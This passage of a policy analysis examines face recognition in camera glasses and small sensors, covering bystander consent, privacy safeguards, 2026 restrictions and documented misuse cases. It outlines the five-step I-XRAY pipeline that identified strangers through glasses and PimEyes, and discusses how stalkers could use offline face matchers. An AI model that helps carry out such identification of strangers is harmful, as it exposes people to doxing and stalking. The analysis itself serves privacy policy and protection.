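Bystanders have trouble making a claim even where the law favors them. All three Apple classes include only people who owned an Apple device, although the plaintiffs say the app also makes faceprints of people who don't own an iPhone. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a man who didn't use Facebook sued because it had scanned his face in friends' photos. A federal appeals court in California ruled against him, holding that BIPA doesn't cover face scans that can't identify anyone.

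She may also be unable to prove that a device scanned her. Kimery (2026), in *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit*, reports that Amazon and its doorbell company, Ring, argued in September that the plaintiffs hadn't shown that a feature for recognising regular visitors had processed their faces. The companies also argued that broader state laws couldn't support biometric claims that legislators hadn't authorised.

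### Why not make the supplier liable?

Holding suppliers liable for every template their software makes would close most of the gap, since suppliers are easier to find than an individual using a $15 board. But the rule would also apply to photo albums that recognize faces. If a phone held pictures of 200 people, its maker would need 200 signed releases under BIPA, many from people who have no account with the company. To request the releases, the company would have to identify these people, and so collect names that a local album never needed. Most companies would probably remove the feature instead, and owners would lose an easy way to find pictures of their children.

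*G.T.* avoids that result and gives suppliers a reason to keep templates off their servers, which protects people from mass theft. But it weakens the incentive to give users a choice. The court dismissed the claim even though the plaintiffs said they couldn't turn face grouping off, and the district court had expressly rejected the argument that possession depends on whether a feature is optional. Mayer Brown still advises companies to let users disable such features and delete the data, but as a way to reduce legal risk further, not as a requirement of the ruling.

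A narrower duty could require suppliers to leave face grouping off until the owner turns it on, and to delete the templates when she turns it off. An album maker could comply with little effort, and nobody would have to identify the people in the pictures. The duty wouldn't stop the man with the recogniser, who would switch face grouping on. His device and a family album may both keep every template in local storage, so a test based only on the supplier's access to the data wouldn't distinguish between their makers.

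## Notice and consent for people nearby

A shopkeeper who checks faces against a watchlist, or a man whose glasses identify strangers on a train, could more easily justify doing so if the people in view had consented. Usually those people get a notice instead, such as a sign at the door or a light on the glasses. A notice tells bystanders what is happening, while consent is their decision to allow it. Consent is valid only if they know about the device, understand what it does, have a real alternative to agreeing and can change their minds later.

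| Condition | Hidden sensor | Shop camera with a sign | Stranger's glasses with a light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | She never learns that it is there | She has to read the sign before she enters the camera's view | She has to spot a small light on somebody's face |
| Understanding | None | "Cameras in use" doesn't tell her that software compares faces | The light may show that he is recording, but not whether software is matching faces |
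| Real alternative | None | Another shop, if there is one nearby without such a camera | Another carriage |
| Withdrawal | She has nobody to ask | She can ask for deletion, but the shop may need a photo of her to find her template | She can object until he gets off the train |

The hidden sensor fails the first condition, so it can't meet the other three. A visible device can fail in the same way, as the Waterloo snack machines did by giving no notice of their cameras. A shop could meet all four conditions by putting a clear sign outside the camera's view and building a second entrance without a camera, but few shops have a reason to do so. A person wearing the glasses can meet the conditions only by asking the people nearby.

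People most need a real alternative to consenting when the other side has power over them. Researcher Elizabeth Anne Watkins told Canadian MPs that gig workers who refuse their apps' face checks are "simply off the app" (testimony on openparliament.ca). Such power also makes silence weak evidence of agreement. In *Mind the Gap*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked 293 people in China how they would react if somebody near them recorded with camera glasses. About 35% said they would passively accept it in a work meeting, compared with 10 to 15% in other settings. The researchers suggest that workplace pressure may discourage people from objecting.

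### Too many devices to ask about

Stewart and colleagues give two reasons why notice and consent fail as sensors spread. Small sensors blend into their surroundings, so people don't know there is anything to consent to. If people were notified of every sensor, answering the requests would take more time and attention than anyone has. A commuter who passed 100 sensors a day and needed 30 seconds to read and answer each request would spend 50 minutes a day on them, or about 300 hours a year.

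The second argument is weaker against a rule that requires consent only for identification. If two of the 100 sensors identify people and the rest open doors or count people, she would spend a minute a day on consent requests. Her phone could also respond automatically, using preferences she had set once. She would then consent to types of device instead of particular ones, which is less informed but much more practical. Neither approach addresses the first argument, because a hidden sensor sends no request.

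Stewart and colleagues add that refusing can be futile because other people's data may reveal something about the person who refused. Suppose nine of the ten people in an office enrol in a face recogniser at the door. If it labels a face "unknown" on an ordinary morning, the tenth person has probably arrived.

### Whether anyone can consent to face surveillance

The law professor Woodrow Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger go further. Selinger and Hartzog (2019), in *The Inconsentability of Facial Surveillance*, argue that nobody can validly consent to face surveillance. They build on the legal scholar Nancy Kim's work on the limits of consent and make two main claims:

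1. The risks to each person are "impossibly opaque", so nobody can weigh them before agreeing.
2. Even if individuals could weigh their own risks, they would leave out a shared interest in being able to go about unrecognised. Each person who agrees helps to make recognition normal for everyone else.

Hartzog and Selinger are also sceptical of consent as a justification for milder uses, including verification and classification. In a shorter article, *Why You Can’t Really Consent to Facebook’s Facial Recognition* (2019), they gave the company some credit for letting users choose, but called its view of autonomy and consent superficial.

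The first claim seems too strong for small systems. People validly consent to surgery without understanding every risk, and a man who enrols in a friend's ten-person gallery can understand fairly well what may go wrong. The claim is much stronger for a database that a company can sell, merge or search with better software in ten years. The second claim doesn't depend on what anybody understands, so giving people better information wouldn't resolve it. But it would also count against many other choices that shift what people regard as normal, such as carrying a phone that logs its location, so its supporters have to show that recognising faces does more damage than those choices.

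EFF would ban government use of face recognition but opposes a ban on private use, which it says would stop people from unlocking their phones by face and would have prevented research that exposed racial bias in the technology. It proposes that nobody should collect a person's faceprint without written opt-in consent, and that companies shouldn't charge people more or make them queue longer for refusing. Carole Piovesan, a lawyer, also defended consent, telling Canadian MPs that people need notice and some say over how others collect and share their face data because they can't change their faces (openparliament.ca).

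Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a trade association, objected to consent rules as impractical. He said in The Atlantic's *Who Owns Your Face?* that anyone may take photographs in public, and that a photographer who later wants to apply face recognition can hardly track down the people pictured to get their consent. He is right about the difficulty, but the right to take a picture doesn't automatically include a right to find out who is in it. The difficulty of getting consent could equally be a reason to forbid the search.

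Diane Poitras, then head of Quebec's privacy regulator, said in evidence on openparliament.ca that people have a very limited ability to give informed consent to such complex technology. She proposed that the law authorise some uses and prohibit others even where people agree. This suits bystanders better than a consent rule, because their protection would not depend on noticing or understanding a device.

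### Do people notice the light or the sign?

The evidence on recording lights in glasses is mostly opinion. Wang and colleagues surveyed 293 bystanders and 232 people who wore camera glasses or might buy them. Only 41.3% of the bystanders and 35.3% of the wearers thought that a light gave sufficient notice. About four in ten bystanders said that people easily overlook the light, and similar shares said that it can't be seen in bright surroundings, that people who don't know the product won't understand it, or that it can be deliberately blocked.

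Before answering, everyone in the survey saw annotated photographs showing where the light was and what it meant, so they knew more than a real passer-by would. The sample was also highly educated, with over 80% holding a degree. The answers show that many people distrust the light, but the survey did not measure how often they would see it.

Snap's Spectacles have a ring of lights that comes on during recording. *Analyzing the Use of Camera Glasses in the Wild* (2019) reports that one wearer said that in most of their clips of people, somebody asks, "What's that light?" These people noticed the signal but didn't know that a camera was running. Clips from wearers can't show how many others didn't notice the light at all. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey of research, points out the same limitation in a two-week diary study, which recorded wearers' accounts of bystanders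 but didn't measure how often bystanders detected the recording.

In a more direct test in 2015, Portnoff, Lee and colleagues switched on laptop webcam lights while people worked in a laboratory. Fewer than half noticed the light during tasks on the computer, and only 5% did during tasks away from it. A light worn on somebody's face may attract more attention than one above a screen, but a bystander has less time to see it and is usually farther away than a laptop user.

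Signs also seem to leave many people uninformed. The Australian consumer group CHOICE surveyed more than 1,000 people in 2022, and 76% didn't know that shops were using face recognition, although some Bunnings and Kmart stores had signs about it. Many respondents may never have visited those stores, so the survey measured public awareness rather than how many customers read the signs.

Audible alerts are harder to miss. In the Chinese survey, 71.7% of bystanders and 58.6% of wearers supported them. Wang and colleagues also interviewed ten researchers and designers and ten wearers in pairs, and one wearer called a loud announcement during photography "so awkward". Audible alerts interrupt everyone nearby, which gives makers a commercial reason to prefer discreet signals.

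### Lights that block the camera, and blurred faces

Makers can also build protection into the device, so that it depends less on the bystander's attention. Izadi (2026) set out Google's plans for its new glasses on 12 November in *Designing for privacy on intelligent eyewear*. *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a light comes on when the wearer takes a photo or video for the gallery. Google designed sensors to detect a covered or altered light and stop the camera. Pogorelec describes this as a design intention and advises organisations to test it before they allow the glasses near sensitive material.

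Even a light that always works turns on only for what its maker counts as recording. Glasses that match a face and delete the frame may save nothing to the gallery, so the light might stay off. One safeguard that Wang and colleagues examined uses different colours for video, AI processing and live streaming. Bystanders could learn more from these colours, but only if they knew what each one meant, and many don't yet recognise a single white light.

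Blurring works whether or not the bystander notices anything. When a wearer asks Google's assistant, Gemini, about a scene, the glasses are supposed to hide bystanders' faces before Gemini processes the image. Pogorelec describes this protection only for questions to Gemini, so it protects bystanders more from Google's AI than from the wearer, whose saved photos may still show every face.

A device can blur every face by detecting faces, without making a template of any of them. Blurring uses power, however, and one wearer told Wang and colleagues that her glasses could already record only four ten-minute videos before the battery ran out. She expected live blurring to reduce that further. Software also has trouble deciding whom to leave visible. Some systems assume that the person the wearer is looking at is willing to be recorded. *BLINDSPOT* (Al Aaraj and Markopoulou, 2025) gives the counterexample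 of a wearer who asks a stranger for directions. The software leaves the stranger's face clear because the wearer is looking at it, even though the stranger never agreed to be recorded.

### Signalling "don't film me"

BLINDSPOT lets bystanders request that their own faces be blurred. They can swipe a hand across their face, or carry a small blinking light or an ultra-wideband tag, a radio device whose distance and direction a phone can measure precisely. The phone checks that the signal comes from roughly where the face is, so that one person can't easily make the request for another. It then blurs the face before storing or sending the video. Al Aaraj and Markopoulou tested the system on a Google Pixel 8 Pro phone, not on glasses.

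The gesture takes effect in about 0.16 seconds but works only within three metres. Two people walking towards each other at 1.4 metres a second each close that distance in 1.1 seconds, so a bystander would have to notice the camera and react almost at once. The radio tag takes about two seconds, in which time the two people come 5.6 metres closer, but she can leave it on and doesn't need to notice the camera. However, she has to buy and carry the tag, and if it always sends the same identifier, it could give others a new way to track her.

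Opt-out signals work only if the camera is built to respond to them. A maker can leave the feature out, and someone who wants to film people secretly will choose a device without it. The wearers Wang and colleagues interviewed also thought opt-out gestures wrongly put the burden on the bystander, and none of them chose gestures for public places. Wearers rated a system that requests permission from each bystander's phone 5.8 out of 7 for protecting privacy but only 2.6 for convenience. One wearer pointed out that at a tourist site he might have to ask 100 people and would miss the moment he wanted to capture.

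### Recognising somebody in order to leave her out

With a permanent opt-out, a person would register once and every pair of glasses would then ignore her. If the glasses rely on her face alone, she has to hand over a template of it, which is the data she wants to protect. The glasses also have to make templates of everyone else in view to check who is on the list. Al Aaraj and Markopoulou criticise an earlier system, Cardea, for relying on faces registered in advance in this way.

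Such a list would also attract attackers, because it would include people with reason to hide, such as those who have left a violent partner. Espressif's models for small chips would fail to recognise someone on the list in up to one comparison in ten, leaving that person unprotected.

Hiding everyone by default removes the need for the list, but face matching still requires templates of people who want the device to recognise them. If a wearer wants her friends left unblurred, the software has to compare every face in view with theirs. A radio tag could avoid this too, because a friend's phone could transmit a signal identifying its owner.

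### The case for blind users

A face recogniser would give blind people and people with face blindness (prosopagnosia) an ability that most people already have. A sighted woman who walks into a party can see which of her friends are there without asking permission, but a blind woman has to wait until they speak. Someone with face blindness sees faces clearly but can't tell whose they are, and may walk past a colleague of ten years. A ban would protect bystanders' anonymity, but part of the burden would fall on people who are already at a disadvantage.

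The case is strongest when the gallery holds only people who enrolled themselves. After being told what the glasses do, a friend would add his face from his own phone, and he could delete it there at any time. The glasses would speak his name only to the wearer, delete all other faces immediately and accept no face templates from the supplier. His consent would meet the four conditions unless he felt unable to refuse a friend who needed help. With ten friends enrolled and a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the glasses would misname about one stranger in 1,000.

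Strangers remain a problem because the glasses would briefly make a template of each one's face too. EFF's rule, read literally, would forbid this because the strangers haven't given written consent. A legislator could exempt templates that a device deletes immediately, arguing that strangers lose almost nothing if the wearer learns no name and keeps no record. Selinger and Hartzog's argument about shared interests would still apply, because people would get used to glasses that recognise faces, and an update could expand the gallery. The exemption would therefore need a limit that the supplier can't quietly remove. NameTag, which had a connection for updates, didn't have such a limit.

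With such a limit, the benefit to the wearer seems to outweigh the small intrusion. The same argument doesn't justify naming strangers. Meta says blind users mostly ask about people they know.

### Restrictions and safeguards in autumn 2026

European concern about covert filming peaked in the summer, particularly in Britain, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Europe Eyes Battle Over ‘Pervert’ AI Glasses* (2026). Most of the measures governments discussed then are still proposals. The table is based on a Reuters survey of 19 November, published in The Express Tribune's *Countries weigh banning smart glasses over privacy concerns* (2026).

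| Place | What the measure covers | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York State courts | Glasses and headgear that can record video or audio, including prescription glasses | In force since 20 July |
| Courts in England and Wales | Meta smart glasses | In force |
| Oslo schools | Smart glasses | In force since August |
| British cinemas | Glasses with cameras | Operators are introducing their own policies |
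| Norway | AI glasses in parks, beaches, museums, shopping centres and public events | Government plans to propose a temporary ban |
| Australia | Glasses with cameras in federal government workplaces | Under consideration |
| Netherlands | All smart glasses | Privacy regulator advises consumers not to buy them |
| European Union | Smart glasses in general | Data protection board has commissioned a report on "social acceptability"; no specific legislation proposed |

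The UK government is weighing a ban on smart glasses because of secret filming, according to Tom's Guide's *UK weighs ban on Meta Ray-Bans and other smart glasses*. The Dutch regulator studied six types of glasses before giving its advice, but it has no power to impose a blanket ban. In the United States, two senators are investigating Meta's glasses. More than 70 people who bought the glasses or appeared in their recordings have sued the company, The News International's *Smart glasses face bans over privacy concerns* (2026) reported in October.

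Existing bans apply to buildings with staff who can enforce them. Visitors to a New York courthouse, for example, hand over their glasses before entering. Norway's proposal would be much harder to enforce because a park has no such checkpoint. It would also affect more of everyday life. *Norway Considers Ban On Meta Glasses' New Facial Recognition Features* (Hawkins, 2026) links the government's interest to facial recognition as well as filming.

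Banning camera glasses from a place means nobody inside has to notice a warning light or answer a request for consent. Wang and colleagues' interviewees gave their highest privacy rating to a similar idea, glasses that switch off their own cameras in sensitive places. Among them, researchers and designers scored it 6.8 out of 7 and wearers 6.0. But satellite positioning can't distinguish between floors of a building, so the glasses might confuse a changing room with the café above it. A ban can also deprive disabled visitors of an aid, and Australia's government has asked for advice on what exemptions such a ban would need.

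Google's safeguards have not yet reached customers. Stinson (2026), in *Google's Smart Glasses Could Fix A Major Privacy Issue For The Public*, reports that the glasses go on sale on 10 December, starting at $395. Google's app store bans apps that use the glasses' cameras to identify faces in real time. The ban protects strangers from most wearers, but Pogorelec mentions no exception for an app that tells a blind user which friends are present.

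Google's terms require wearers to agree not to record people without permission, and the company may disable the glasses of anyone who breaks those terms. Bystanders are not party to that agreement. KSL's *Google knows smart glasses have a privacy problem* asks what bystanders should do once they know a wearer is recording. They can walk away or ask the wearer to stop. If they complain to Google, they will probably have to describe a stranger, and the company will have to work out which pair of glasses that person was wearing.

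## Misuse by individuals, organisations and governments

*Misuse* is the deliberate use of a device, or of the data it produces, to violate someone's legal rights. Breaking Google's terms by filming a stranger with a wearable device is therefore not necessarily misuse, because it may be legal. Legal rights include human rights, which bind a government even when its own laws allow the surveillance.

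If a shop checks faces against a list of suspected thieves, and the manager adds his former wife to the list so that his phone buzzes when she walks in, he is misusing the system. If the software flags an honest customer by mistake, that is an accident, but such accidents can become misuse if the operator knows they keep happening and carries on regardless. If a hacker copies the list, that is a security breach. Scanning everyone with a tribunal's approval, as Bunnings did, is lawful, though customers may object.

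This definition leaves out some behaviour that most people would call abusive. A lawyer quoted in CNA's *Smart glasses and the law in Singapore* (2026) explains that filming in public is not automatically illegal in Singapore, because people generally can't expect privacy there. The same clip could therefore be lawful in one country and lead to prosecution in another.

### Covert filming with camera glasses

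Most recent accusations against individuals concern filming, not recognition. Collins (2026) reports in *Your Glasses Shouldn’t Be Able to Dox Me* that more than seven million pairs of Meta's glasses were sold in 2025. She also describes a Manhattan restaurant worker who discovered that a customer's video of him had drawn over two million views on TikTok, and who stopped working with customers as a result.

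By mid-September 2026, Paris prosecutors had opened at least one criminal investigation into covert filming with smart glasses, according to The News International's *France probes smart glasses in sexual harassment and privacy cases* (2026). A week later, Tech Times UK's *'Like He Had Betrayed My Confidence'* (2026) reported several investigations, after complaints that men had secretly filmed women and made money from the videos. YAC News' *Meta glasses used to film women and girls without consent* (2026) lists further cases in Spain, South Korea, Japan and the United States. These are accusations, and the reports describe glasses that recorded people without identifying them.

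One US case shows how a recording can help the police. Officers in Milton, Georgia, accuse a man of using camera glasses to film a 13-year-old girl's bedroom window. According to WSB-TV's *Smart glasses used to spy into teen girl’s bedroom, police say* (2026), they matched a dog in the recording to one they later saw in the suspect's home. A device that logged only when somebody was in the room would not have captured pictures of the girl, but it also would not have given police the image of the dog.

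The best figures come from a University of Sydney analysis of 350 public Instagram videos linked to "pick-up artists", men who film themselves approaching women. *Smart glasses pose new harassment risks, new research suggests* (University of Sydney, 2026) reports that about 60% of the interactions in a group of covertly filmed videos were potential harassment. In about 150 of the 350 videos (43%), women also faced abusive comments online. Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers found a link between how covert the recording seemed and how severe the harassment was.

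These percentages describe videos that men chose to publish in a community known for such behaviour. They don't measure what share of glasses owners film people secretly, or how many people have appeared in such videos without knowing. Some commenters revealed women's personal details, so a man who publishes a video can expose a stranger's identity without using face recognition.

These men want an audience, so the platforms that host their videos can still intervene. Instagram began acting against covert videos from Meta's glasses in July 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The Sydney researchers doubt that ordinary moderation will catch many of these videos, because a clip of a man chatting to an uneasy woman contains no nudity or explicit threat.

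### Stalking and partner abuse

Stalkers usually want information for themselves, so they have no reason to publish it. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics estimated from a survey that 3.4 million people aged 16 or over experienced stalking in 2019, and that 29% of them reported it to the police. The estimate covers acts ranging from sending unwanted messages to following somebody home, and doesn't show how many stalkers used a device that recognises people.

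In Texas, Telesforo Aviles, a technician for the security company ADT, pleaded guilty to computer fraud in 2021 for spying on customers through their home cameras. He had secretly added himself to about 200 customers' accounts and looked into their homes more than 9,600 times, choosing women he found attractive. He did not need recognition software to do this. Prosecutors could count his visits because he made them through online accounts.

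A man watching a former partner would find a sealed module that reported only "person present" nearly useless, but he would get more from an offline face matcher with her photograph enrolled. Measurements on small chips make such matching plausible, at least in good light and at short range. Its use in partner abuse remains hypothetical, however, because no conviction for it appears to be public.

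### The Harvard students who named strangers

In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, showed how camera glasses could help somebody identify a stranger. Henkel and Kremer (2024), in *Could Strangers Become a Thing of the Past?*, describe the system, called I-XRAY, which worked in five steps:

1. A pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses filmed the people in front of the wearer and streamed the video to Instagram.
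2. A program watching the stream picked out their faces.
3. PimEyes, an online search engine for faces, looked for other photographs of the same person on the web.
4. The students' software looked for a name associated with those photographs.
5. It then searched public databases for details such as a phone number and home address.

In the students' video, Ardayfio greets a woman at a station by name and suggests that they met through a local foundation. She agrees and stands up to talk to him, although they have never met. 404 Media's *Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses* reports that the students tried the system on some people who didn't know about it.

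The video shows that the method could work, but it includes only selected successes, so it doesn't show how often the method failed. It failed on a 404 Media reporter who had opted out of PimEyes, according to LISNews' *Meta smart glasses can be used to dox anyone in seconds*. The students didn't release their code, and instead published advice on leaving such databases. An incident monitor, described in the OECD's *Harvard Students Use Meta Ray-Ban Glasses for AI-Powered Doxing* (2024), nevertheless classed the project as a misuse of AI that had led directly to harm. The label was generated automatically and is not an official ruling.

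The glasses only recorded video. Other cameras would also have worked, but the students chose these because they look like ordinary glasses, according to Engadget's *Students used Meta's smart glasses to automatically dox strangers via Instagram streams*. A small chip could have detected and cropped the faces, but it could not have identified them.

An offline version would need its own collection of faces from the web. Clearview AI, which sells face search to US police, collected three billion photographs, according to Lee and colleagues' study of AI privacy incidents. Templates of these faces would fit on a large memory card, but false matches would be an even bigger problem than in the gallery of 12 million faces discussed earlier. At Espressif's published setting, each search would return about 300,000 wrong pictures. The operator would also have to collect the photographs and keep the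 names and addresses up to date. The server was therefore needed to name arbitrary strangers, which a cheap local device couldn't do.

Using a server also meant a company could refuse to help. PimEyes banned the students' accounts, according to Biometric Update's *PimEyes says Meta glasses integration could have ‘irreversible consequences’*. It had also blocked access from 27 countries, citing fears that governments would use the service to target dissidents. But a company can refuse only the misuse it notices. The students had announced what they were doing in a video with over 20 million views, whereas a stalker would keep quiet. Henkel and Kremer mention reports that people had already used PimEyes to stalk women and girls.

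### Workers, tenants and customers

Organisations often watch people who can't easily leave. Lee and colleagues describe employers that collect data from workers' smartwatches and webcams to track performance and absence, and a university in Nanjing that monitored attendance with recognition systems. Of the 321 incidents they examined, 124 involved identifying people, including 73 in physical places such as shops and classrooms. The incidents come from press coverage before August 2023, and the researchers didn't sort them by where the model ran.

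Few of these practices are clearly misuse, because the law often lets an employer or landlord monitor a building. In 2019, a Brooklyn landlord dropped a plan to install face recognition at the entrances of an apartment complex after tenants objected, fearing surveillance of their homes. The landlord had not broken the law by proposing it.

The Chinese carmaker XPeng put cameras in its shops to count visitors and analyse their age and gender, and captured more than 430,000 faces. In 2021 a Shanghai regulator found that it had collected them without consent and fined it. Suppliers of small sensors promote this kind of customer counting as harmless. XPeng's cameras fed a wider system that processed the pictures, but a sensor that released only totals could have met much of the same business need.

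The case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid shows how accidents can become misuse. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company's face recognition had wrongly flagged thousands of customers as likely shoplifters, and that employees had followed some of them around the shop, searched them or accused them in front of their families. It also alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, and that errors were more likely in Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but agreed not to use face recognition for security for five years. The system's database held tens of thousands of people, far more than a cheap chip could search reliably.

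### Sorting people by apparent ethnicity or gender

Sorting people into groups requires no gallery of known faces, so it is easier to run on a small device than identifying a stranger. Warden and colleagues fear that sensors could distinguish ethnicities or "gender presentations" and let an organisation discriminate on a large scale. Banbury and colleagues, who tested person detectors on groups labelled by perceived age and gender, warn that somebody could misuse such labels to classify people without their consent. Both warnings are hypothetical. The researchers also fear that somebody could use a person detector to trigger a weapon.

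The evidence is stronger for larger cameras. In 2019 the Chinese manufacturer Hikvision advertised a camera as able to analyse whether a person was Uyghur, a member of a mostly Muslim minority, or Han, the country's majority. It removed the page after the trade publication IPVM asked about it. The advertisement is evidence that Hikvision offered the product, but not that any particular customer used it. Hikvision presented the analysis as a feature of the camera, but such security cameras have far more computing power than a microcontroller.

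Hikvision claimed an accuracy of at least 90%. If that means the camera sorts nine in ten people correctly in each group, and 100 of 10,000 passers-by are Uyghur, it flags 90 of them. It also flags 10% of the other 9,900 people, or 990. Only about 8% of the alerts would then be correct:

90 / (90 + 990) ≈ 8.3%

The camera still picks out nine in ten Uyghurs, so its errors do little to protect them. The errors also expose many other people to the same treatment. A shop that used such a device to refuse entry would be discriminating even against people the software had misidentified, because it would be excluding them for an ethnicity the shop believed they had.

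A cheap device that sorts people would be hard to detect from outside. A door might open for some people and not others, with no record of the reason. A customer would probably need to compare experiences with many others to notice the pattern.

### Footage that gets a second use

Sometimes an organisation collects data for one purpose and uses it for another. Lee and colleagues found this *secondary use* in 39 of the 321 incidents they studied. For example, the dating site OkCupid gave users' photographs to the AI company Clarifai, which built a service that estimated the age, sex and race of faces.

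Doorbell footage can reach the police in a similar way. Yu and Chen's *PACAS* cites findings from Senator Edward Markey's investigation that Ring, an Amazon company, had repeatedly given recordings to police without the owners' consent. Ring told the senator in July 2022 that it had done so 11 times that year, in cases it judged to be emergencies. US law allows companies to disclose data in some emergencies, so these cases are better described as disputed use than as proven misuse. The recordings came from Ring's servers, and handing them over did not require face, object or sound recognition.

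In a clearer case, German police investigating a death in Mainz in 2021 obtained data from Luca, an app that recorded restaurant visits so that health offices could trace Covid infections. They used it to find witnesses, and prosecutors later admitted that there had been no legal basis for this. Lee and colleagues class Luca among the incidents in which AI didn't change the risk, because officers could have misused an ordinary visitor list in the same way.

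Yu and Chen designed a camera system that keeps recordings on the owner's devices, so the manufacturer has none to pass on. They assume the owner is trustworthy, so the design doesn't protect a woman whose former partner owns the camera.

### Protesters, minorities and officers' phones

Governments can combine recognition with records no private person could obtain. Lee and colleagues cite a police platform in Xinjiang, the region of China where most Uyghurs live, that draws on security cameras, devices that detect nearby phones, bank records and family-planning histories. They also cite reports that US police used Clearview to identify Black Lives Matter protesters. This evidence comes from journalists and human-rights researchers. Both systems depend on central databases.

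In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated the rights of Nikolay Glukhin, a protester who had ridden the Moscow metro with a life-sized cardboard figure of a jailed activist. Glukhin said police had used face recognition to identify and find him, but he had no direct proof because Russian law didn't require officers to record their use of the technology. He would probably have lost if the Court had demanded a technical record, but it accepted his account, partly because the government didn't deny it or offer another explanation.

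In March 2025, Hungary's parliament passed a law allowing police to ban events such as Budapest Pride and to use face recognition to identify people who attended anyway. Tens of thousands still marched that June, and police said afterwards that they would not penalise participants. The law shows that the government was willing to permit this use of face recognition, but not that police identified anyone with it.

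In 2025 US immigration officers began using a phone app called Mobile Fortify. An officer photographs somebody's face, and government servers compare it with a large collection of official pictures. According to a Department of Homeland Security document that journalists obtained that year, people can't refuse the scan, and the government keeps new photographs for 15 years, including those of US citizens. In January 2026 journalists reported court testimony that the app had given two wrong names for one detained woman. Illinois and Chicago challenged the app's use in court the same month.

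In this case, the phone mainly takes the picture and displays the result. An officer could search a short watchlist on the phone without a connection, but identifying almost anyone in the street requires the servers. The servers can also keep a record of every search, which courts could examine if the law allows it.

British police also search custody photographs on a central system. In a test published in December 2025, the National Physical Laboratory found that at one setting the software wrongly suggested a match for 0.04% of white people, 4% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people. Journalists reported that police chiefs had earlier raised the match threshold to reduce the bias, then reversed the decision because forces complained of fewer leads. No court has found this to be misuse, but returning to a setting known to produce these errors is much harder to excuse than the original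 errors, which were accidental.

### What local recognition adds to each abuse

Abusers who run a model locally can avoid paying for a subscription, leaving a network trace and relying on a company that could refuse them service. How much this helps them depends on the kind of abuse.

| Abuse | Subscription | Network trace | Company able to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filming strangers for an online audience | Usually unnecessary already | Remains, because the wearer posts the video | Remains, because the platform can delete it |
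| Watching for one known person | Removed | Removed if the operator collects the log by hand | Removed after the sale |
| Naming arbitrary strangers | Remains, because the operator needs a search service | Remains | Remains |
| Sorting people at a door | Removed | Removed | Removed after the sale |
| Searching government photographs | Little obstacle to a state | Remains on government servers | A state can often compel a supplier or build its own system |

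On-device recognition makes the most difference when someone is watching a person they know, because an offline device would leave less evidence than ordinary camera glasses. EFF says recordings from such glasses will probably be stored online at some point.

If a stalker wants an alert the moment his target leaves home, the device needs a radio, and its signals may pass through a phone network or a router that keeps records. If he avoids the radio, he has to return to read the memory card, and somebody may see him. Even without a network trace, the device itself can carry evidence, such as fingerprints, a serial number or the face template he enrolled.

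An employer or a shop gains less, because it probably already has an internet connection and an account with a security company, so a local system mostly saves it money. More worryingly, a supplier would no longer hold records that a worker or regulator could demand. A small device could also let a repressive government listen for forbidden words in places without a connection, but such a government has other ways to watch people that don't depend on a shop-bought chip.

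### Why confirmed microcontroller cases are scarce

Confirmed cases of people misusing a microcontroller to recognise others are very hard to find. The camera glasses were used to film, the students relied on PimEyes, and the police systems searched central databases. Misuse of small chips may be rare, or people may seldom discover it.

A simple calculation shows how little the absence of cases can prove. If *n* people misuse such devices, and each case independently has a probability *p* of becoming public, the chance that none does is

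(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The probability that no case has become public stays above 5% until the number of cases, *n*, reaches about 3/*p*, where *p* is the chance that any one case becomes public. Suppose one victim in ten finds the device, 29% of those report it, police examine the chip in one reported case in ten, and one in ten of those examinations becomes public. Then *p* is 0.1 × 0.29 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.029%, and there could be about 10,000 cases without it being surprising that none were public. The 29% comes from the stalking survey, but the other figures are guesses. If *p* were 10%, more than about 30 cases would be unlikely to all stay hidden.

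Several things could keep *p* low. Warden and colleagues expect manufacturers to build these modules into everyday products, so a victim may find what looks like an ordinary lamp. Police who find a small camera may not think to check whether it recognises faces. A chip that sends no radio signal is also harder to detect than camera glasses. Fortune describes a free app, Nearby Glasses, that warns people when Meta's glasses are close, but such an app relies on radio signals.

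There are also good reasons to think the misuse really is rare so far. A jealous man can buy a location tracker or an ordinary camera and have it working the same evening, and the tracker will follow its target across a city. A face matcher on a bare microcontroller board takes some skill to set up and may fail in the dark. Men who film women for attention want a good picture, and microcontrollers are poorly suited to providing one.

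The lack of known cases therefore probably means that such misuse is still rare. It is rare because the technology is inconvenient to use, and suppliers have a commercial reason to make it easier. If a shop sold a $30 lamp that could learn a face from a photograph and needed no account, a stalker would need no technical skill. The first cases might then remain unknown for years, because nothing about the lamp would give victims a reason to open it.

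## Checking what a device does and controlling its sale

A woman who finds an unfamiliar lamp in her hall, or a regulator inspecting a shop's people counter, may want to know whether the device recognises individual people. If it sent its pictures to a company, the company's records could help show this. An offline device leaves no log on a server and may have no account linking it to an owner. Anyone can buy the parts, so a list of customers wouldn't narrow the search for the owner much.

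The program on the chip is also hard to examine. Suppliers usually combine the operating system, the model and everything else in a single file, so a tester has few ways to examine one part by itself. According to Warden and colleagues, when a customer builds somebody else's wake-word model into a product and it malfunctions, engineers have to recreate the customer's whole program on a simulator to find out whose code is at fault. An outside inspector usually lacks the source code and may not even be able to copy the program off the chip, because the locks that stop thieves from reading stored face templates also block inspectors.

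An inspector can still test how the device behaves. Pointing a person detector at people and at empty rooms soon shows whether it works as described, but doesn't rule out a hidden function. For example, a lamp that responds to one enrolled face would not react to a thousand test photographs of other people.

### What a datasheet documents

Engineers choose ordinary sensors by reading a datasheet, which lists properties such as size, voltage and operating temperature. In *Datasheets for Machine Learning Sensors*, Stewart, Warden and colleagues (2023) propose adding information about the model, its training data, privacy and security, environmental impact and the measured performance of the finished device. They wrote one such datasheet for a person detector they built and another for a commercial partner's sensor.

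Their own detector takes a picture every second and sends out only a score. The compressed model classifies 75.5% of its test images correctly. It reports a person in 23.9% of the images without one and misses the person in 25.1% of the images with one, error rates too high for a burglar alarm.

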